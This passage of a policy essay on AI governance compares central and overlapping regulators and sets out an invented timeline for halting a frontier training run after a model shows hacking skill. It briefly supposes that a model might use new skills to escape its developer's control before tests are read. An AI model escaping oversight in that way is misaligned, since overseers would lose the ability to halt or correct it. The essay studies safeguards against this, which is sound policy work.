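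A central body also gives companies a single organisation to lobby, and if it fails, no other may be ready to take over. Governments can reduce these risks by renegotiating its rules periodically or giving them expiry dates, much as Intelsat's founders began with interim terms. Cihon and colleagues warn that locking in a badly designed central body could be worse than having none, though they don't think either centralisation or fragmentation is always better.

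Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist, made the best-known case for several overlapping authorities, which she called a polycentric system. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared police forces in American cities and found that the right size depended on the task. Small and medium-sized forces generally patrolled and answered calls at least as well as large ones, but larger organisations were better suited to running specialised services such as crime laboratories.

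Overlapping regulators can also correct one another. In March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed off Indonesia. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the European Union did so the day after that. The American regulator, which had approved the design, still said it saw no basis for grounding the aircraft, but it did so a day after the European Union. If the world had relied on the American regulator alone, more people might have flown on a dangerous aircraft.

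Regulators can similarly keep a dangerous AI model off their own markets, and a mistaken refusal would affect only their own territory. They have much less power over training. A European official can't switch off a data centre in Texas, even though a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it.

A limit on training therefore needs a common rule, but perhaps not a global organisation. The United States, China and the European Union together have about 95% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to figures in The Korea Times. An agreement among those three would cover most frontier training and could be stricter than one that nearly 200 countries had to accept. They could share inspectors and incident reports, while each still decided which products to allow. Other countries would still depend on rules they hadn't helped to write.

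### A dangerous capability found during training

This invented case shows how the safeguards could work together under an American law. Halfway through training, a developer's model breaks into a simulated hospital network without human help, which no earlier model could do. Congress has already listed this capability as one that requires a halt.

| Time | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
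| Hour 0 | Training stops | A senior engineer or an embedded evaluator |
| Hour 6 | The developer reports the result to a federal agency | Nobody, because the law requires it |
| Hour 24 | The agency orders a 72-hour hold on training and use of the model | One duty officer |
| Day 4 | The agency extends the hold to day 30 and gives written reasons | The agency's head and a deputy |
| Day 10 | A judge hears the developer's appeal | The judge, while the hold continues |
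| Day 30 | The hold ends unless the agency proves that it needs more time | A court, which can add up to 60 days |
| Month 3 | Training resumes with conditions | Two of three separate bodies |
| Month 6 | The agency publishes a report, and Congress questions it | Committees that include the opposition |
| Month 9 | A mini-public considers whether the limit was too strict or too loose | Congress, which must reply in public |
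| Year 2 | The agency's power to order holds expires | Congress, if it votes to renew |

An engineer can stop training within minutes without losing much progress, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training. The agency's order covers only this model, so customers can keep using the company's other products. The developer receives detailed reasons by day 4, unlike Anthropic when the government demanded restrictions on Fable 5 in June.

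During the hold, the developer can restart training only if two of three bodies agree: the agency, an independent inspectorate and a panel of scientists appointed by Congress. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous restart, the chance that at least two do is 2.8%. But if all three rely on the same tests from the developer, the chance could be close to 10%. The inspectorate therefore needs its own access to the model and its own testers.

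The conditions for restarting could include a temporary ban on using the model to build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes Amodei's November outline for legislation, which included a possible 60- to 90-day wait before developers could use a powerful new model to help build a more advanced one. The outline would also let the government block models that failed independent tests. Amodei said Anthropic had already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, so a delay of that length seems bearable for at least one large developer.

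If OpenAI had been required to report within 24 hours what its staff found on 27 June 2026, officials would have known 13 days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

Such a system would produce false alarms. If a developer had ten alarms in a year and nine were false, three-day holds would needlessly stop its training for 27 days. A developer could avoid holds by not looking for dangerous capabilities, so the law would have to say which tests to run and when, and punish developers that skipped them.

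The hold also works only on copies that the developer controls. A spy might have stolen the weights, or the model might have used its new skills to escape before anyone read the test result. Developers would need to isolate a model before testing it for such skills, and the agency would need to check the isolation as well as the results.

Pressure to end the hold early would grow if a foreign rival were close behind. A government that thought it was a year ahead could accept a three-month delay fairly easily, but one that thought it was a month ahead might tell its agency to approve the restart. The court and Congress could resist that pressure for a time. An agreement that imposed the same hold on the rival's model, with inspectors to confirm it, would remove much of the reason to restart early.
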